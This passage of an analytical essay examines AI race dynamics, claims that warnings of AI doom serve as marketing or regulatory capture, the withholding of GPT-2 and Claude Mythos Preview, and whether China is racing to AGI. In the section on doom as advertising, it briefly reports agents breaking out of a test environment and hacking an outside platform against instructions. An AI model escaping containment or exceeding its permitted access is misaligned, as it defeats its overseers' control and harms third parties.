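This is a powerful reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It has less force against people like Sacks, who define winning as market share. It also does not fully answer Anthropic's more recent claim that the contest has no finish line, although the pressure to cut corners applies there too.

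Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. If their illustrative payoffs are read to fit that definition, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

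With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. That threshold is very low because of the payoffs chosen. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth 11, both would always race, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the disagreement is about whether sole possession of superintelligence is worth more than a world in which nobody has it. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that sole possession is worth less than it appears, but the table does not prove it.

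### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) groups the dangers differently. A country that starts a race may lose it, may trigger a war, or may win but then lose control of the system. The risk of losing is easy to forget when the country arguing for a race expects to win.

They are less certain about war than Katzke and Futerman. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself might cause similar alarm. An AI race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even a false belief that AI could destroy a country's nuclear weapons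 might make its leaders quicker to use them in a crisis.

This partly eases the worry about war but makes loss of control more likely, because leaders who do not take superintelligence seriously will not take its dangers seriously either.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington would use part of a lead in AI to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, because the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals.

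### If only one side holds back

Supporters of the race reply that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this argument formally. If states value relative power above absolute safety, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, so every state cuts safety to the lowest level it can accept. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when the catastrophe would hit everyone. In its model, however, competitors always deploy AI too early, which supports the claim that racing creates danger. The paper denies only that any competitor can escape that danger alone.

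An example from Katzke and Futerman supports the other side. In their example, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. America considers these outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the 20% chance to below 10%, so much depends on whether each country could check that the other was complying.

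They are optimistic about this because arms control tends to fail when inspections reveal too many other secrets, whereas a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was doubtful by 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence were developing it through the same general-purpose models they sold to the public. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

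The reply is therefore a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against seeking an agreement, and it gives little reason to go faster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that speeds up because it fears its rival's progress may accelerate that progress. The reply also depends on the other side racing regardless, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to do so.

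Some measures would reduce the danger without giving up a lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend publishing research on how to control AI, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its systems. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A safety method that barely slowed development would help even in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams skimp on precautions only because precautions slow them down. A government could also stop saying that the contest will leave the loser at the winner's mercy. It would give up no chips or engineers by doing so, though Beijing would have reason to doubt the change while American export controls stayed in place.

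## The case that warnings of doom are a sales pitch, a distraction or a bid for protection

The critics of racing take the danger of AI seriously. Other critics ask who benefits from talk of danger, and suspect the companies of using such talk to advertise, to distract or to win protection from competitors. People often treat these three charges as one, but evidence for one may not support another.

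### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism accepts inflated claims about a technology and spreads them by presenting them as dangers. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* gives an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who argued that alarm about political manipulation on Facebook "supports Facebook's sales pitch". If Facebook's advertisements can swing an election, they can presumably also sell products.

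Later writers applied the idea to the companies. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Marx (2026) wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue AI bring press coverage and impress investors. The media scholar Serazio (2026) made the point as a joke in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails".

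Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of the people giving the warnings, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. This makes the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch more plausible but less damaging, because a warning can help sales and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms, for example, profit from accurate warnings that house fires kill.

The usual reply to the sales-pitch theory is that hardly any industry sells products by announcing that they may kill the buyer. Brian Merchant, whom Techdirt quotes, answered that "scaring off customers isn't a concern" for a company whose product is fearsome power. That could be true of generals and investors, but it is less convincing for someone choosing a chatbot. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The ones he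 describes show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If danger attracted ordinary customers, the commercials would probably feature more of it. Investors are the likelier audience, although Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026.

Seymour also argues that the danger is imaginary. He writes that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that the warnings depend on mistaking researchers' descriptions of its behaviour for real causes inside it. But a chess program can beat a human player without wanting anything. A day later, Leigh Phillips replied in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), citing a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, against explicit instructions to stay off the internet. The incident is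 weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, but it shows that software can act against its makers' instructions whether or not it has goals in Seymour's sense.

### GPT-2: a warning that came too early

Two companies have withheld a language model because of its dangers, which gives critics something to check. The first was OpenAI, which announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed modest fears: misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and the training code, and published a much smaller version. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the work. The phrase "too dangerous to release", which people still attach to GPT-2, does not appear in the announcement.

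EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and others accused it of generating hype. But GPT-2 was a real technical advance. A former OpenAI intern recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that in late 2016 they had searched an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence, and said they were shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

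OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months. By August, more than five other groups had reproduced the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. OpenAI published the full version in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public.

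People later used stronger models to produce spam and propaganda, so OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about how soon they would matter. Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, accepted much of this. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark as saying that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of predicting their timing, scale and severity. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

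OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 is better evidence of bad forecasting than of marketing. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but its announcement invited readers to apply for jobs. It set up a for-profit arm the next month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But a company that only wanted attention had no need to publish its own doubts or invite others to study the release. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, who were not trying to sell GPT-2, also withheld the largest versions of a similar model, GROVER.

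### Mythos Preview: a danger that others could check

Anthropic made a more specific claim in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first.

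Outsiders could check parts of Anthropic's account. The maintainers of the affected software had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many others, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints of a text that reveal nothing about its contents. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the original text, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash.

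The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview and called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to take over an entire simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show what the model could do against a well-guarded company.

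The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors and that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work. The institute's results count against his first point. In February 2026 it had estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview substantially exceeded that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did too. Anthropic's model was therefore less exceptional than the publicity suggested, but GPT-5.5's result also supports Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread.

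In June, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. New safeguards block risky requests about hacking or biology and usually pass them to a weaker model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, concluded that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle", as OpenAI had with GPT-2.

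This is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and it still restricted the version without those safeguards to vetted partners. But Anthropic itself decided that two months of work on safeguards was enough, when it had strong commercial reasons to think so.

The warning was also good for business. Once partners' free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. In the same announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the newsletter of computer scientist Andrew Ng's company, found elements of a publicity stunt in the launch but allowed that the caution might be justified,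 and both judgements seem right.

### Danger as distraction

Lennard thinks it hardly matters whether executives believe their warnings, because talk of extinction lets them avoid answering for known harms. She found it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting AI as the work of geniuses whom outsiders cannot understand, so journalists treat the companies' employees as the natural authorities on whether AI will kill everyone. The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint that the promise of AGI serves as an argument to end all other arguments. A dispute about wages or electricity bills looks petty next to the end of disease or of humanity.

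The most concrete evidence comes from 2023. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) points out that the safety commitments companies made to the White House that year applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". They therefore did little about products already on sale. Altman won praise in the Senate for discussing future dangers, but he brushed aside questions about privacy and copyright. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan) adds that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models.

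These examples show where officials put their effort, but not that they would have done more about discrimination or privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction. Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before ChatGPT existed.

The timing Lennard points to is also evidence against her argument. The heads of the leading companies signed their statement on extinction in 2023, and mass opposition to data centres grew over the next three years. If they meant the warnings as a distraction, the warnings worked badly. A later section covers experiments on readers that test more directly whether such warnings distract people.

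Ball's stronger claim, that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, does not fit the history. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and O'Sullivan traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and I. J. Good in the 1960s. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Not all of today's warnings come from people with something to sell, either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

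O'Sullivan argues more carefully that the companies took up an old idea because it was useful to them. He adds that the idea spread partly because effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, paid for research and encouraged its members to work in government. This helps explain why officials heard about extinction so often, but it has no bearing on whether they should have believed the warnings.

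Some critics on the left refuse to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, says the more important divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears automated surveillance may both want to limit the same companies. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of AI, call it "dangerously inadequate" to dismiss doom talk as advertising.

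Exaggeration can also directly cause harm now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and medicine before it is ready. For example, an officer who has heard that AI might outwit humanity may trust its list of targets too quickly.

### Danger as a route to protection

Critics on the left tend to say that warnings help companies escape regulation. Investors and people on the political right make nearly the opposite complaint, that the warnings bring regulation and the largest companies want it. They allege regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or its largest firms, shape the rules for their own benefit. For example, a licence costing $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in revenue, but would force a start-up with $5 million in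 revenue to close.

Andrew Ng, who invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen had made a similar argument that June, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen argued that some people who warn about AI are sincere, and that chief executives stand to profit from the resulting rules. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* likewise describes people who may have reached their views in good faith but are "being exploited by others with different intentions".

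Hinton answered Ng that he had left Google to speak about the threat, which hardly fits a big-company conspiracy. This is a good defence of Hinton, but Andreessen's argument allows for sincere people like him. A better test is which rules the companies request and who would pay for them.

OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 gives some support to the charge that warnings of doom are a bid for protection. O'Shaughnessy warned that requiring a licence before training would make it hard for small businesses and open-source developers to compete. Altman told senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects, and licences for only the most capable models would spare most start-ups. But they would apply to companies that were about to catch up with OpenAI, the rivals it had most reason to fear.

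The best-known version of the charge came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House. Clark had published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

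In a written response a week later, Amodei said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company therefore had no reason to harm them. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and he pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

This largely answers the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over its larger rivals, since it was already publishing the kind of plan the law would require from them. The advantage was probably small, because OpenAI and Google were publishing such plans too. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had pointed to export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

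Investors who oppose regulation also have a financial interest. An industry can capture its regulators by persuading them to write no rules, and that saves the owners of start-ups money.

### How to tell marketing from alarm

A frightened executive and a cynical one could give the same speech, so the speech is weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 80% of sincere executives and 60% of cynical ones would warn the public about extinction, hearing the warning raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 57%. A leaked memo in which the executive urges colleagues to delay a profitable product because it is dangerous would be stronger evidence. If 40% of sincere executives and 5% of cynical ones would write that memo, it alone would raise the chance from 50% to 89%.

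Private statements are better evidence than public ones of whether the warnings are sincere. Someone who uses fear as marketing should sound more worried in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reported the reverse. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He is only one witness, and internal messages from several companies would be much stronger evidence.

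The dangers a company chooses to report are also evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. A company using danger to sell AI would talk about models that are too clever and stay quiet about safeguards that fail or products that give bad medical advice. A sincere company would report those embarrassing dangers too, and let outsiders check all its claims. Anthropic did well on allowing such checks with Mythos Preview, because it made specific claims that others could later prove wrong.

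If a company campaigned for a rule that raised the cost of its own current products and exempted its smaller competitors, that would be telling evidence against regulatory capture. SB 53 exempts smaller competitors but barely raises Anthropic's costs, because Anthropic was already doing most of what the law requires.

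## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI

The case for beating China and the case against racing both depend on what China is doing. People who say the United States and China are in an AI race may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry: companies in the two countries compete for customers | Competing products, price cuts, customers who switch |
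| Military competition: each country's armed forces want better AI than the other's | Doctrine, budgets, contracts and weapons |
| Competition to spread products: each government wants the world to use its country's AI | Export promotion, foreign users, attempts to write global rules |
| A state-led sprint to AGI: each government is trying to build AGI before the other | Orders to build it, chips and money concentrated in a few laboratories, secrecy |

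American and Chinese AI companies do compete commercially. Chinese models have customers abroad, sometimes including American technology companies, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Chinese companies also compete hard with one another. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China.

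The two countries are also competing over military AI. According to He and Heeks, the Chinese army is moving towards "intelligentized warfare", and the Pentagon has a strategy for achieving "decisive superiority on the battlefield". But an army can use AI to find targets or plan supplies without having AGI, so military spending is weak evidence that either country is racing to build it.

Both governments openly want to spread their countries' products. In its July 2025 plan, the White House sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American technology. A year later, President Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference by promoting open-source technology and challenging American influence over the rules for AI, as AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports.

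The serious dispute is about whether there is a state-led sprint to AGI. The case for beating China depends most on this claim, because winning customers in Brazil would not let a country dominate its rivals for ever.

### The case that the sprint is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2018 paper on the dangers of race rhetoric, concluded in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, but he does not claim that China neglects AI.

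Chinese planning documents support him. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to put AI to use across industries, and its most urgent priorities are boosting the economy and coping with an ageing, shrinking population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that surpasses people.

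Transformer also found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. *More than meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's national computing programme, East Data West Compute, aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025. But in 2023 the country's capacity was spread across 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres. A government racing to AGI with scarce chips would probably give most of them to one or two laboratories. Spreading capacity this widely looks more like an attempt to serve the whole economy.

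The gap in spending is also large. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can pay for AI from its other businesses.

Data centres give a better measure. The research group Epoch AI describes one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, in its directory entry *Huawei Horinger*. The site has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), Epoch put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would be only about 12% of Colossus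 2's current capacity.

China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. AI chips need this fast memory, and Nvidia also gets more computing out of each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Anthropic cited higher figures, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

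These figures are strong evidence that China would struggle to win a sprint. They are weak evidence that it does not want to win one, because a country can be far behind and still be trying as hard as it can. American export controls also cause part of the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. How Beijing distributes its chips is therefore better evidence of its intentions than how many it has.

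### The evidence on the other side

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. A company's goals are not state policy in either country, but if the goals of OpenAI and Anthropic count as evidence that the United States is racing, the goals of these Chinese companies should count as evidence that China is too.

Chinese developers do not all mean the same thing by AGI. Several prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Researchers who believe this have less reason to put all their money into ever larger language models.

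In 2026, Chinese developers also began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year, as Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

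That last ambition appears in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), by the blogger jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. The difference matters because a company that expects AI to match people may see a huge market, while one that expects AI to vastly surpass them may see a contest for permanent power.

Officials now discuss superhuman AI as well, mostly as a danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI with aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no Chinese publication of such standing had given a stronger warning (cited by jacquesthibs). Thorbecke reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework also warns of a "self-accelerating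 trend". A government could read these warnings as a reason for caution or as a reason to build such AI first. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and in September Beijing rejected American calls to do so (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

Chinese models are also much stronger than the shortage of chips might suggest. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (2026). Chinese companies could therefore stay fairly close in a sprint. But publishing a model gives it to every rival, which makes sense for a company that wants users but very little sense for a country that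 wants lasting dominance. The practice could change, since Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (2026).

Beijing has also started to guard its technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

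These measures show that Beijing regards AI as strategically valuable, as it would in any of the four kinds of competition. They are much less strict than the secrecy around nuclear weapons, which Rendall and colleagues use as a comparison. They also exempt laboratories' published models, which a state would hardly do if it expected one of those laboratories to win control of the world.

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the opposite view, describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. That would require Chinese leaders to believe that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. Some American leaders plainly believe this, but there is little public evidence that Xi does, although he has taken a greater personal interest in AI. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical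 injustices' in AI era*, describes Xi's appearance at the July conference as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy.

Outsiders could be missing a Chinese AGI project. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. But large data centres are hard to hide, so a project would probably escape notice only if it were much smaller than those of the American companies.

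On the evidence available in December 2026, China is competing hard in AI, but its government is probably not making an all-out effort to build AGI. The case for this conclusion was stronger in 2025, before *Qiushi* wrote about an intelligence explosion and Chinese laboratories began to advertise AI self-improvement.

### Can the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. For that to happen, Americans would have to say that China is racing, the US government would have to respond by speeding up AI development or restricting China, and Chinese leaders would have to conclude that they are in a race and start racing to AGI themselves.

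A version of the argument has appeared in Chinese state media. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), published in the magazine Beijing Review, says that race stories can become "performative". If each side assumes that any restraint will let the other get ahead, speeding up looks rational to both. American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions. The reasoning is sound, but it also suits Beijing, which would like Washington to lift those restrictions.

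Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a country that races ahead in AI often speeds up its competitors, because they quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer its advances. This can happen even if the Chinese government ignores American speeches.

The reactions of Chinese officials and researchers give some evidence about whether American talk affects Chinese beliefs. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The comment is the clearest example of American words affecting a Chinese debate, but it comes from one unnamed person and is about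 the difficulty of arguing for safety, not a decision to build AGI.

China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan within days of the American plan. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that it emphasizes open-source collaboration across borders and shared resources. Chinese officials must have prepared most of it before they saw the American plan, so its timing does not show that it was a reply.

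Beijing has responded to the chip controls more forcefully. It denounced them as the product of a "cold war mentality" and vowed to retaliate against American "containment", according to He and Heeks. By September 2026 this suspicion extended to talk of slowing AI. After Amodei called for a slowdown that would not let China take the lead, China rejected the idea that it was in "malicious competition" with the United States, according to BBC Mundo's *China rechaza la idea de que está en una "competencia maliciosa"*. Chinese experts argued that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who wanted to press on shared the aim of containing China. Sputnik, which reported their view in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026), is Russian state media and has its own reasons to publicise it.

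### Reacting to words or to chips

Export controls and talk of a race usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one China is responding to. A government responding to a shortage of chips would pay for chip factories and encourage engineers to do more with fewer chips. If American talk of a race had convinced it that AGI would decide the future, it would put AGI at the centre of its plans, direct chips to a few favoured laboratories and keep its best models secret.

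So far China's behaviour fits the shortage better. Jin and colleagues studied how often developers forked software projects related to language models, or copied them to modify. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among projects associated with China and by only 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards making models cheaper to adapt and run.

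This evidence is correlational, and forks measure programmers' activity rather than the Politburo's intentions. New controls also attract speeches and headlines, which may account for some of the response. Better evidence would come from periods when American words and actions diverged, such as when Washington loosened some chip controls while still talking about winning the race. If shortages drive China's behaviour, its companies should then buy more American chips and put less effort into replacing them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, largely because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. But Beijing might keep funding replacements because Washington could cut off the supply again.

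Internal Chinese documents would help more. If officials justified a new AGI programme by citing Aschenbrenner's essay or the White House plan, that would be good evidence that talk of a race had led to the programme. If they cited a shortage of chips instead, that would count against the idea that such talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

China also has its own reasons to want strong AI, and would want it even if Americans had never mentioned a race. Technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, before American talk of a race became widespread. According to analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026), when Xi warned in July 2026 that AI could create "new historical injustices", he drew on a long-standing Chinese story about the harm of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions.

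Progress in AI is another explanation for the change in China's language during 2026. Chinese laboratories could see American models proving famous conjectures and writing most of their developers' code, which gave them reason to pursue self-improvement regardless of American rhetoric. The fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore reasonable, but there is little evidence that it has come true. American policy has very probably strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, but nobody has shown that American talk has persuaded Beijing to race to AGI.

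### The race among American companies

The evidence for a race to AGI is much stronger inside the United States. American companies say that they are building AGI or superintelligence, spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for it, and watch one another closely. Most of Anthropic's serious rivals in pursuing recursive self-improvement are American. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage that describes the existing race to AGI as one "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

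OpenAI has nevertheless described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win". This presents a contest between companies as a national one, so a rule that slows OpenAI appears to help China even if it would mainly help Google. The United States would need China's cooperation to end a race between the two countries, but it can regulate a race between companies in California by passing a law. If Chinese laboratories are a few months behind, it could still set rules that delay those companies by less than that without losing the lead.

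## Whether the companies mean their warnings: the 2026 proposal to slow down together

In 2026 the heads of several of those American companies said that they wanted to slow down together. That was easy to say, so what they gave up is better evidence of whether they meant it. A costly signal is an act that supports a statement because someone who did not mean the statement would be unlikely to accept the loss or risk involved. For example, a restaurant owner who lets inspectors in at any hour and posts their reports gives customers better evidence of a clean kitchen than one who only says it is clean, because the owner of a dirty kitchen would avoid that risk. An AI company's acts can be judged by how much the company gave up, who could verify it, and whether a company that only wanted to look responsible would have done the same.

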